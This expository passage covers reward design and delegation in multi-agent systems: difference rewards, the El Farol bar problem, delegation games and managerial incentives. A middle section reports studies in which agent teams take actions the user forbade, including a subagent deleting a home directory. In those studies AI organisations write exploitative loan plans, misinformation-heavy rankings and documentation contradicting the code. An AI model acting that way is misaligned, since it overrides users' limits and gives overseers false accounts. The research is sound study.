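To show such failures, Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds. Two agents move one cell at a time, losing one point for each step and earning 50 for reaching a target. The global goal is to collect all the targets in as few steps as possible. Some agents were planners that computed a short route from a map. Others learned by reinforcement learning and saw only their own position and that of the nearest target. Both types worked out their behaviour without considering the other agent and met it only in the test, as robots from different manufacturers might.

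In the first world, five coins lie along a quarter circle. The left-hand agent starts equally far from the coin at the upper left and the coin at the lower right. If it heads for the lower right, the other agent gets there four steps earlier and then takes the remaining coins one by one, while the left-hand agent trails behind and collects nothing. The group needs 20 steps. If we credit each coin to the agent that picks it up, the other agent ends with 5 × 50 − 20 = 230 and the left-hand agent with −20. Yet the left-hand agent made no mistake by its own specification, because if it had been alone, the lower-right coin would have been just as good a place to start.

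The other world has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent has to reach a target on the far side. Either agent would reach its target if it were alone, but both start at the same distance from the door, so they arrive together and neither can get through. They stay there until the trial ends at its 30-step limit.

Altmann and colleagues fixed both failures without showing the agents the global goal. For the planners, they changed the penalty for each step. In the coin world, a step in row y now carried a penalty of 0.55 + 0.05y instead of 1, which slightly favored the upper rows and broke the tie. In the two rooms, they varied the penalty across the grid so that the agents' lowest-penalty routes to the door had different lengths. For the learning agents, they changed the observations. A coin now appeared further away if another agent stood on the path to it, and an agent about to tie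 with another at the doorway received an extra target to touch first.

After the repair, one agent collected two coins and the other three. In 20 further layouts with 2 to 12 coins, 15 of which had produced chasing, the changes saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, the learning agents finished in 13 steps on average and the planners in 16.8. One of ten training runs failed in the coin world and four of ten failed in the two rooms, and the step counts exclude these runs.

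The designer doesn't care which row a robot walks in, so the new step penalties describe the designer's wishes less accurately than the uniform penalty did. They work better because they make up for what each agent doesn't know about the other. The best objective for one member of a team is therefore not always the one that matches the team's goal most closely. But the designer could choose those penalties only after seeing the failure and studying the map. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are very simple, and that the learning agents' fix can still fail when two paths meet just before the same coin.

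### Rewarding an agent for its own work or the team's

Wolpert and Tumer looked for a general rule that would give each agent a suitable reward, so that designers wouldn't have to repair failures one at a time. They compare the task to writing antitrust law, but such law can only adjust interests that people already have. The designer of a team of artificial agents can choose everything the agents want, and so doesn't need auctions or other ways to get participants to reveal their preferences honestly. The designer loses this freedom when the agents serve different people.

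Suppose two agents can each survey one of two sites, worth 10 each, and a site counts once however many agents are there. Let G be the team's result. If both agents are at the same site, G is 10, and if they split up, G is 20. The designer could pay each agent its own share of the site it surveys, or pay each agent the whole of G. Wolpert and Tumer's alternative is the difference reward, which is the team's result minus what the result would have been without that agent:

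Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

When both agents are at the same site, each has a difference reward of 10 − 10 = 0, because the other would cover the site anyway. If one moves to the free site, its difference reward is 20 − 10 = 10. The table shows what an agent receives if it stays or moves, including a case where the free site is worth only 4.

| What the agent does | Own share | Team reward | Difference reward |
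|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the shared site, worth 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Moves to a free site worth 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Moves to a free site worth 4 | 4 | 14 | 4 |

If the free site is worth 10, an agent gains by moving there under all three rewards. If it is worth 4, an agent rewarded with its own share stays where it is, because 5 is more than 4. Staying together is therefore a Nash equilibrium under that reward, although the team gets 10 when it could have had 14. The team reward and the difference reward both rise by 4 when one agent moves.

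The two rewards always agree in this way because the amount that the difference reward subtracts does not depend on what agent i does, so it cancels out when the agent compares two of its own options. Rewards with this property are called factored. Under a current definition, from *COSAC* (2026), if one agent changes its action while its teammates' actions stay fixed, that agent's reward must rise exactly when the team's does. The coin-chaser would have had no reason to continue under a difference reward, because the other agent would have collected all five coins in the same 20 steps anyway.

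A weaker requirement is that any change that makes every agent better off should also make the team better off. Rewarding each agent with its own share of G meets this requirement, since the shares add up to G. But the requirement doesn't cover the move to the site worth 4, which makes the mover worse off and its teammate better off. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, showed how badly a team can do with rewards that meet only this requirement.

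### A bar with 168 visitors

Their experiment used a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle introduced by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Each week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. An empty bar is dull and a packed one is unpleasant, so a night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the team, which is highest at six visitors. At six a night, the bar can comfortably hold only 42 visitors a week, so the best plan is to send six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh, ruining that night.

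Agents with the difference reward found this plan. After 2,000 weeks of a typical run, they earned the team an average of 13.05 a week, compared with 6.01 for agents that received the team reward and 3.25 for agents that received their own share. The agents that received their own share had spread out evenly, about 24 to a night, so every night was badly overcrowded.

This follows from the formula. An agent rewarded with its share of a night's value gets almost nothing on the overcrowded night. It would get 0.31 by joining a night with six visitors, so it moves. But a seventh visitor lowers that night's total value from 2.21 to 2.18, so an agent given the difference reward would get about −0.03 for moving and does better to stay in the crowd. That is acceptable for agents with no interests of their own, but if each served a different person, the 132 people whose agents stayed in the crowd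 would object.

The team reward is also factored, but it is noisy. The weekly total depends on 168 choices, so one agent can hardly tell whether its own choice helped. Agents with the team reward took 6,500 weeks to reach the best plan, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with the difference reward.

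### What the designer has to know

To compute a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for G that can score both what happened and an imaginary version with one agent's contribution removed. The designer also has to know which parts of the system the agent affects. The method blanks out everything the agent influenced and scores what is left, so it doesn't require simulating how events would have gone without the agent. But if the agent's early choice changed what its teammates did later, the designer has to blank out those later actions too, and they are easy to miss in a complicated system.

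The bar is an easy case for the difference reward because an agent mainly affects attendance on the night it picks. It can calculate its difference reward from that night's attendance alone, whereas the team reward requires attendance on all seven nights. In practice, the difference reward can greatly reduce the information each agent needs. According to *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), rewarding every router in a network by the team's result requires giving each one the throughput of the entire network at every step.

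In general, no set of rewards can be both perfectly aligned with the team's result and perfectly free of noise for every agent, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. One variant of the difference reward compares an agent's action with the average of the actions it might have taken, instead of with its absence. This gives the agent a clearer signal but requires the designer to know more about what the agent might have done.

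Even perfectly factored rewards don't guarantee the best result, because they only account for changes by one agent at a time. Suppose our two surveyors are at separate sites worth 10 each, and a third site is worth 30 but needs both of them. If one goes there alone, G falls from 20 to 10, so neither goes, although going together would raise G to 30. The difference reward also omits anything that G omits.

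### Goals split in words

A team of language models seldom has a formula for G. Usually a lead agent reads the principal's request, breaks it into subtasks and describes each one in a message to another agent. Each local specification is then a paragraph that a model wrote and the principal may never read. It is incomplete in the same way as an objective written by a person, except that a model left something out, possibly at several points in one job.

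According to *When to Use Subagents* (2026), splitting a task tends to help when its parts depend little on one another, while a single agent often does better on tightly linked work. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegating searches to other agents. When a question depended on information that the lead model lacked, delegation could make answers much less accurate, and the same model did much better by using the tools itself. Recurring causes included queries that the lead agent distorted when passing them on and information lost between agents.

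A team of agents can lose track of the user's limits as well as facts. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user asks for some work but rules out certain actions. In one, the agents must check a company's pending payments and prepare them for approval, but must not issue any. The agents have access to the tool that issues payments throughout, and nobody tries to trick them.

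| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Team under supervisors | 11.7% | 97.1% |
| Network of equals | 0.7% | 86.1% |

Teams with one level of supervisors took an unauthorised action in 2.7% of tasks, and those with three levels in 19.8%. A single agent did so in at most 1% of the same tasks. The teams with more levels also had more agents and more handoffs, so the number of levels may not be the only cause.

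It makes sense that the limit gets lost while the goal is passed on, because an agent can't start a subtask without a goal and has to ask for it, but it can finish one without noticing that a limit is missing. Xu and colleagues describe a serious case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

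Xu and colleagues also tried two defences. Checking every pending action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a written policy down from agent to agent worked much worse, because it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required and cut completion by up to 36.3 points.

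### One agent against an organisation

The limits in those tasks came from the user. A language model also has limits from its own training, such as not helping a bank exploit poor customers. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether these limits still hold when agents work in a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They define an AI organisation as a group of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and share a goal. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations built on the same model. In every task, the most profitable solution was not the most ethical one.

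A simulated consultancy received ten tasks, each based on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who extend their loans and pay late fees. Managers, specialists and interns email one another about the request, and a communication director writes the proposal. For comparison, a single agent got a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion among them before writing, so that role-play alone would not explain any difference between it and the team.

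In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who had to get a colleague's approval for their work. One program had to pick the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a set in which false stories attracted more views than true ones. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

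Seven language models from different providers graded the proposals on a scale from 1 to 7. They used criteria from consulting competitions for the business score and eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution for the ethics score. The researchers scored the programs without judges, by running them and measuring the views and false articles, or the cost per patient and the missed cases. They rescaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Shen and colleagues stress that "ethics" here means following a published specification, not being ethical in every sense.

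With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better at business and worse at ethics than single agents on average. In a blog post of the same title, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report that on the loan task the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In their published examples, the single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans and financial education. The organisation proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000, offering refinancing that would keep people in debt for longer, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

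In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations for ethics on the 1 to 7 scale. Refusals account for about 22% of this gap, because single agents refused more often and refusals automatically counted as ethical. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. The gap also remained within individual tasks. On a plan to expand a social media company, for instance, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

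The business gap is harder to interpret because, under the grading instructions, a proposal loses business points if it turns to a "more generic or ethical problem" than the one the client posed. A single agent that offers the bank an honest alternative therefore loses points whether or not the alternative would make money.

Language models may also give higher scores to cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters were paid crowdworkers who did not know which system had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. The gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large, and it hardly changed when the researchers excluded 14 refusals. Human and model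 scores correlated moderately, at 0.57. Only one person rated each proposal, so the check can't measure how much people agree with each other.

### Results for each model

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with four more models.

| Model | Business scores | Ethics scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Organisation higher | Organisation much lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Similar | Organisation lower, most clearly when prompts told agents to ignore ethics |
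| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly equal, except on the news task | Nearly equal, except on the news task |
| GPT-4.1 | Single agent equal or higher | Low for both |
| GPT-5-mini | Single agent often higher | No general gap |

OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, so a low score by that standard is only weak evidence that they don't behave as OpenAI intended. Shen and colleagues therefore graded the GPT models again, using criteria from OpenAI's Model Spec. Organisations still did worse on only some tasks, such as the loan task, where the gap was 1.4 points. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so they barely functioned as an organisation.

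These results suggest that a large gap occurs only when a single agent behaves well and a team is competent enough to carry on without the members that object. GPT-4.1 seems not to have behaved well enough as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini seems not to have been competent enough as a team. This is a guess, because the results cover only five models.

### What went wrong inside the organisations

The transcripts show agents focusing on their own subtasks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned web searches or financial projections did not. If the manager had not written a limit into a subtask, it tended to be missing from the team's work. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 organisations relied on a language model alone, almost always without explicit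 safeguards.

Agents that objected had little effect. The other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, and the director assembled the proposal from what the rest supplied. If an agent working alone refuses, the client gets no plan, but an organisation can work around a member's refusal. Some agents also attached warnings to an unethical plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training that makes agents helpful to whoever asks, including one another.

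In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying the system would minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. The brief had limited false stories to 5% of recommendations, but they made up 88%, compared with 20% for a single agent. Nothing in the code suggests that any agent chose to sacrifice accuracy for views, and the second agent may simply have misunderstood what the ranking was for. Shen and colleagues accept that some alignment failures in teams are really failures of competence.

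These explanations come from reading transcripts. The researchers did not remove the suspected causes one at a time to see whether the gap shrank, so the transcripts cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### Attempts to close the gap

The software teams had a step for colleagues to review and approve work, but they still produced less ethical programs than single agents did. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In one case, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. There were no teams without the approval step for comparison, so it may still have prevented some failures.

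Rearranging the organisation also had little effect on ethics. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, including strict hierarchies, flat groups and random networks. The share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics mattered much more than the arrangement. Adding even a few of these agents to a well-behaved organisation lowered its ethics score without a proportional gain in business.

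Switching to a better model helped on some tasks. The researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, which had gone through safety tests designed for agents, and measured how much the single agent's ethics advantage shrank.

| Task | Advantage with Opus 4.1 | Advantage with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Despite the consultancy's average, a few organisations still scored very low on the tasks about a car plant and an election. The organisation's business advantage there also fell from 0.55 to 0.06. Perhaps much of that advantage had come from proposals that a well-behaved agent would not write.

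On the news task, single agents and organisations both scored 0.21 higher on ethics with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1, so the gap between them stayed the same. An organisation of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. That might satisfy a developer who only needs a team to reach a certain standard, but one who tests single agents to predict how a team will behave would still have overestimated the team's ethics score on this task.

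Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic situations, one agent keeps to its developer's specification and an organisation built on the same model does not. An earlier version, for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, had the bolder title *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The current title uses "can be" instead of "are". The study covers two kinds of work, enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and the raters were not experts in ethics. Other designs might produce teams that behave better than a single agent. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current ones.

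Shen and colleagues leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future work. Xu and colleagues had success with a check that compared each action with the original request. The same check could help on the news task, where the brief set a limit on misinformation. It would probably do little for the loan task, because the bank's request did not forbid exploiting poor customers. The rule against doing so came from the model's training, so a checker would need to compare the finished proposal with both the client's request and the developer's specification.

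## Agents that each serve a different person

The agents on a team all work towards one client's goal. In the shoe release, by contrast, Ana and Ben each choose what their own assistant pursues, and each is affected by the other's choice. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls this a delegation game.

In one model, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The model needs two sets of utilities for the same outcomes. The agents' utilities determine what the agents do, and the principals' utilities determine how good the result is.

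### Two cars and two roads

Two self-driving cars, each with one passenger, can take the motorway (A) or a beachfront road (B). Each car's objective gives it 6 for taking A and 2 for taking B, minus a congestion penalty of 3 if both cars take A or 2 if both take B. The passengers have their own utilities. Each pair of numbers below gives the value for the first car or passenger, then the value for the second.

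| Routes | Cars' utilities | Cars' average | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beachfront road. Both therefore take the motorway and get 3, although they would average 4 if they took different roads. Neither switches, because the car that moved to the beachfront road would get only 2. If they tossed a coin to decide which car took the motorway and which took the beachfront road, each could expect 4.

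The passengers average 2.5 when they could have had 5. Part of the loss comes from a failure of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would like. The first passenger enjoys the beach, but the car's objective favours the motorway. The cars also fail to cooperate, since they end up on the same road.

In this example, better control would probably be enough. If each car had exactly its own passenger's utilities, the first could take B and the second A, and neither would gain by switching. The reverse, with the first car on A and the second on B, would also be an equilibrium, but each passenger would get only 3. This equilibrium is fragile because either passenger would still get 3 if only their own car changed roads.

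### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment (what the agents prefer) and capability (how well they act on those preferences).

| Measure | What it compares | Value when both cars take A |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's preferences with its own principal's | 1/3 for the first car, 5/6 for the second |
| Individual capability (IC) | An agent's choice with its best response to the others | 1 for both |
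| Collective alignment (CA) | The agents' preferences with one another | 1/3 |
| Collective capability (CC) | The agents' average utility with the worst equilibrium and the best possible average | 0 |

Since the same preferences can have utilities on different scales, we have to put both functions on a standard scale before comparing them. In the road example, we subtract the midpoint between the highest and lowest utility and then divide by the largest number that remains, ignoring its sign. The first car's utilities of 3, 6, 2 and 0 become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1. Its passenger's 2, 3, 4 and 3 become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap between the two is 4/3, at the outcome B, A. Individual alignment is 1 minus half that gap, or 1/3. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. (With this simple measure, some preferences that are not quite opposite also score 0. The general definition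 uses a distance that avoids this.)

Collective alignment measures how closely each agent's standardised utilities match those of an imaginary agent that pursues the group's average, giving more weight to agents whose utilities vary more. It is 1/3 for the cars and about 0.63 for their passengers, so the cars' objectives conflict more than the passengers' wishes do.

Individual capability measures how far an agent gets from its worst available utility to its best, given what the others do. If the other car takes A, a car can get 2 or 3, so one that picks at random averages 2.5 and has a capability of 0.5. Collective capability applies to agents that make no individual mistakes, and measures how far they get together from the worst equilibrium to the best possible average utility. For the cars this gap runs from 3 to 4, so an average of 3.5 would score 0.5. The definition is general because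 it doesn't depend on whether the agents cooperate through messages, binding promises, social norms or anything else, but for the same reason you can't tell from a high score how they managed to cooperate.

### A limit on what the principals lose

The main theorem combines these measures into an upper limit on the principals' loss:

ŵ\* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

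A hat marks quantities that belong to the principals. The left side is the best average utility that the principals could have had, ŵ\*, minus the average they get, ŵ. The right side adds up the possible causes:

- **(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ)** is the loss from agents with the wrong objectives. Here n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is how much principal i's utility varies between outcomes, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure distance.
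- **w₀ − w_ε** is the loss from individual mistakes. The agents' average is w₀ in their worst Nash equilibrium and w_ε in the worst outcome that agents of their actual capability could settle into.
- **(1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)** is the loss from poor cooperation, where w\* is the best average the agents could reach.
- **r** converts the agents' utility into the principals'.
- **R** corrects for agents whose utilities are on different scales from their principals'. It is zero if the same conversion rate fits every pair, and a suitable choice of r also makes it zero if the agents are in perfect collective alignment.

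For the two cars on the motorway, the alignment term is 2 × (1 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/6), or about 2.33. There are no individual mistakes, and the cooperation and scale terms together add about 1.33, so the limit is about 3.67. The passengers actually lose 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. They would lose only 3.5 even in the worst outcome in the table, so the limit rules out none of the outcomes. The theorem seems more useful for separating the causes of a loss than for predicting its size. Its prediction is better if the cars have exactly their passengers' utilities. The alignment and scale terms are then zero, and with no cooperation the limit is 2, which is exactly what the passengers lose in the fragile equilibrium, where they average 3 instead of 5.

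Collective alignment hardly features in the theorem because it affects how good the best outcome can be. The two cars would average 6 if both could have their favourite outcome at once, but the best average they can achieve is 4. A separate result limits this gap to at most (K Σ mᵢ/n)(1 − CA), which for the cars is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as the actual gap.

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random delegation games and varied one measure at a time. Increasing any of the four measures raised the principals' average welfare. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordination is easy when there are so few options. The payoffs were random numbers, so the results do not indicate how real AI systems score. Capability would be particularly hard to estimate in real systems. An observer can compare two parties' preferences over the outcomes that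 occur, but to judge capability, the observer has to know what else the agents could have achieved.

### Good agents with bad results

In the shoe release, both assistants served their buyers faithfully and both buyers still did badly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals in this position can lose almost everything (Lemma 2 in their paper). Suppose two assistants face another prisoner's dilemma, in which each can share a resource or grab it, with these utilities for their principals:

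| | Other shares | Other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| Grabs | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Both assistants grab, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of 98% of the range from worst to best. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the loss as close to 100% as we like.

Lemma 4 shows that near-perfect collective alignment is not enough either, so the problem can remain even when the agents' preferences conflict very little. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma. In the usual form of this game, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of euros from 2 to 100. It pays both owners the lower of the two claims, plus €2 for whoever claimed less and minus €2 for whoever claimed more. If the owners' assistants both claim 100, each owner gets €100. But an assistant that claims 99 against 100 gets its owner €101. Against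 99 it is better to claim 98, and so on down, until both claim 2 and each owner gets €2.

The two owners want nearly the same thing, since their payments never differ by more than €4. By the measure used for the cars, their collective alignment is 0.96, yet they lose 97% of the range. If the airline allowed larger claims, both figures would approach 100%. The bad result requires agents that follow their incentives all the way to the minimum claim. People usually claim far more than that when the bonus is small.

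Small mistakes can also do far more harm in a group than with one agent. Suppose two assistants each write half of a joint grant application. If both halves are complete, the grant is awarded and each principal gets 100. Otherwise, each principal gets only feedback on their own half, worth 1 if that half is complete, 0.95 if it is slightly careless and 0 if it is missing. If both halves are slightly careless, each assistant gets its principal 95% of the most it could, given what the other has done, so its individual capability is 0.95. But each principal gets less than 1% of what two complete halves would have brought them.

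Lemma 5 shows that such games exist for every level of error, however small. In many other games, small mistakes do much less harm, and they can cause only small losses if every near-equilibrium lies close to a true one. An agent acting alone doesn't pose this danger, because if it gets 95% of what is available, it loses only 5%.

Suppose every agent has its principal's preferences, chooses perfectly, and cooperates with the others to reach the highest average of the agents' utilities. Even this guarantees the principals only a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that no change could make one principal better off without making another worse off.

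Suppose Ana and Ben must share a delivery slot. A morning slot gives Ana 10 and Ben 4, an average of 7, while an evening slot gives Ana 6 and Ben 9, an average of 7.5. Ana's assistant has her exact preferences, but its utilities are three times hers, 30 and 18. Ben's assistant uses his utilities unchanged. The agents then average 17 for the morning and 13.5 for the evening, so they choose the morning, even though it has the lower average for Ana and Ben themselves. Each assistant is still perfectly aligned with its own person, because individual alignment ignores scale, and the morning slot is Pareto-optimal, because Ana prefers it.

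The agents achieve the highest average welfare for their principals if each agent's utilities equal its principal's multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for every agent. We cannot learn that factor by observing Ana's choices, for the same reason that we could not learn Harsanyi's weights that way. If "good" means the highest average welfare, then Sourbut and colleagues' conclusion that alignment and capability are together sufficient for good outcomes also requires this common factor.

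### When a different objective serves the principal better

The theorem treats each agent's objective as given and penalises any difference from its principal's. But a principal can sometimes do better with an agent that has different preferences. John Vickers made this point about companies in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985), using the example of a monopolist whose market another firm might enter.

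Suppose the monopolist earns 10 alone, 5 if it shares the market peacefully and 2 if it starts a price war. The newcomer profits from peace and loses money in a war. A manager who maximises profit will choose peace once the newcomer has arrived, so the newcomer enters and the owner gets 5. If the owner instead hires a manager who cares enough about market share to fight, and the newcomer knows this, the newcomer stays out and the owner gets 10. The owner therefore earns more by hiring a manager whose objective is not simply to maximise profit.

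In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) worked out what happens when every owner can do this. Two firms sell the same product, and each firm's manager decides how much to produce. Suppose the first buyer would pay 30 more than a unit costs to make, and every unit that either firm produces lowers the price by 1. The profit on each unit, the margin, is then 30 minus the firms' total output. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 10 units, the margin is 10, and each firm earns 100.

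Now suppose the first owner also pays the manager a bonus of 7.5 for each unit produced, and lowers the fixed salary so that the manager costs no more overall.

| Managers' objectives | Output | Margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 10, 10 | 10 | 100, 100 |
| The first also gets a bonus of 7.5 a unit | 15, 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| Both also get a bonus of 6 a unit | 12, 12 | 6 | 72, 72 |

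The bonus makes the first manager produce more than would maximise profit given the rival's output. The owner gains because the rival's manager, who still maximises profit, cuts production in response. The bonus makes the plan to produce 15 credible. Without it, the rival would have no reason to believe an announcement of that plan, because a manager who maximised profit would produce only 11.25 if the rival cut back to 7.5.

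The second owner can do the same. When both do, the best bonus is 6, and each firm earns 72. If one owner then dropped the bonus and the other kept it, the one who dropped it would earn 64, so neither does. In general, if a is the highest price anybody would pay, c is the unit cost and b is the amount the price falls for each extra unit sold, the bonuses reduce each firm's profit from (a − c)²/(9b) to 2(a − c)²/(25b). Fershtman and Judd's managers receive a share of revenue instead of a bonus per unit, but the effect is the same. For example, if a unit costs 30 to make, an objective of 80% profit and 20% revenue is equivalent to a bonus of 6.

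The best objective to give an agent therefore depends on what objectives the other agents have. Each owner wants only profit and could state that aim without error or omission, yet both give their managers an objective different from their own, and both earn less as a result. Customers benefit, buying 24 units instead of 20 and paying 4 less for each. If the firms' costs differ, production also shifts towards the lower-cost firm.

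The direction of the change depends on how the firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities, each owner wants a manager who keeps prices high, because the rival's manager will then raise prices too. Owners therefore penalise sales, and both firms earn more while customers are worse off. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that these incentives move the outcome towards perfect competition when firms set quantities and towards collusion when they set prices.

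A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants its manager to maximise profit. Among competing firms, the advantage of changing a manager's objective shrinks as the number of firms grows. The strategy also works only if managers know one another's incentives or learn them over time. Real companies seem to respond to this condition. Bloomfield found that revenue-based pay was more common where committing to compete aggressively would bring a larger benefit, but only where companies credibly disclosed executives' pay.

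### Misinforming one's own software

The same incentives arise when the agents are programs. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who each enter some private facts into a learning program, which then acts for them repeatedly. Advertisers do this when they use automated bidding. The programs minimise regret, which here means that in the long run each does about as well as if it had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight.

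Kolumbus and Nisan show that users can often do better by giving their own agents false information. In their version of the two firms, each user tells an agent what a unit costs to make. The true cost is 30, and each user earns 100 if both report it truthfully. A user who reports 22.5 while the other reports the truth earns 112.5. If both users choose their reports strategically, they report 24 and earn 72 each. (These profits are the original example's 1/36, 1/32 and 1/50 multiplied by 3,600.) With positive costs and both firms active in the market, truthful reports are never an equilibrium.

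The agents in this setting do not need to know one another's objectives, unlike the managers in Fershtman and Judd's model. A program that learns only from the other firm's output will still cut its own production when that output rises, so only the human users have to think strategically.

Misreporting sometimes helps users or leaves their utilities unchanged. In one small game that Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, it raises one user's utility from 2 to nearly 3 and also benefits the other. In games like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, users have reasons to misreport, but in equilibrium they get the same utilities as if they had been honest. Companion work found that users gain by misstating how much they value an item when learning agents bid for them in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Economists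 expect people who bid for themselves in such an auction to be honest.

This undermines a natural division of labour, in which the user states a goal and the developer makes the agent pursue it. If an agent faithfully pursues its instructions, users have a reason to distort them. In the two-firm case, a developer who inferred users' goals from these instructions would conclude that production is cheaper than it is.

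### Giving every agent everyone's welfare

The losses in these games arise because each agent serves only one principal, so the obvious remedy is to make every agent maximise total welfare. All the agents then share an objective, and collective alignment is perfect. For the two firms, the effect depends entirely on whose welfare is included in the total.

| What both agents maximise | Total output | Firms' combined profit | Customers' gain | Total |
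|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms' combined profit | 15 | 225 | 112.5 | 337.5 |
| Their own firm's profit | 20 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Their own firm's profit and a bonus of 6 a unit | 24 | 144 | 288 | 432 |
| The combined gain of firms and customers | 30 | 0 | 450 | 450 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. If the agents maximise the combined welfare of the two owners, they form a cartel, and the total gain to owners and customers is smaller than if each agent served only its own owner. If the agents count customers equally, the price falls to cost and the firms earn nothing. Giving the agents a shared objective therefore still requires deciding whose welfare counts and how much, which is the problem of aggregation.

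Owners also have a reason not to adopt the shared objective. Suppose both agents maximise the firms' combined profit, and the first owner switches to an agent that maximises only the first firm's profit. The second agent still aims for the total that maximises combined profit, 15 units, so it cuts its own output whenever the first agent produces more. Eventually the first firm produces all 15 units and earns 225, while the second produces and earns nothing. An agent that gives everyone's interests equal weight is therefore easy to exploit, and its owner has good reason to replace it.

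Even if nobody defects, a shared objective does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. When both agents maximise the firms' combined profit, any division of the 15 units is an equilibrium, including one where a single firm makes them all. Cars that maximise their passengers' average can get stuck, as the two surveyors did when neither would go to the third site alone. If the cars have settled on A and B, with an average of 3, the average falls to 1.5 if only the first car switches and to 2.5 if only the second does. This equilibrium was fragile when each car served its own passenger, but the shared objective makes it stable. A single message could get two cars out of it, though messages may help less when the principals disagree about which equilibrium is best.

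Concern for others can even keep agents in arrangements that selfish agents would leave. Suppose two companies split the €1,000 monthly cost of an old data service, and a new service would cost €100 in total, however many companies used it. A selfish agent switches because its company would pay €100 instead of €500, and the other then follows. An agent that minimises total cost stays, because the total would rise to €1,100 if only its company switched.

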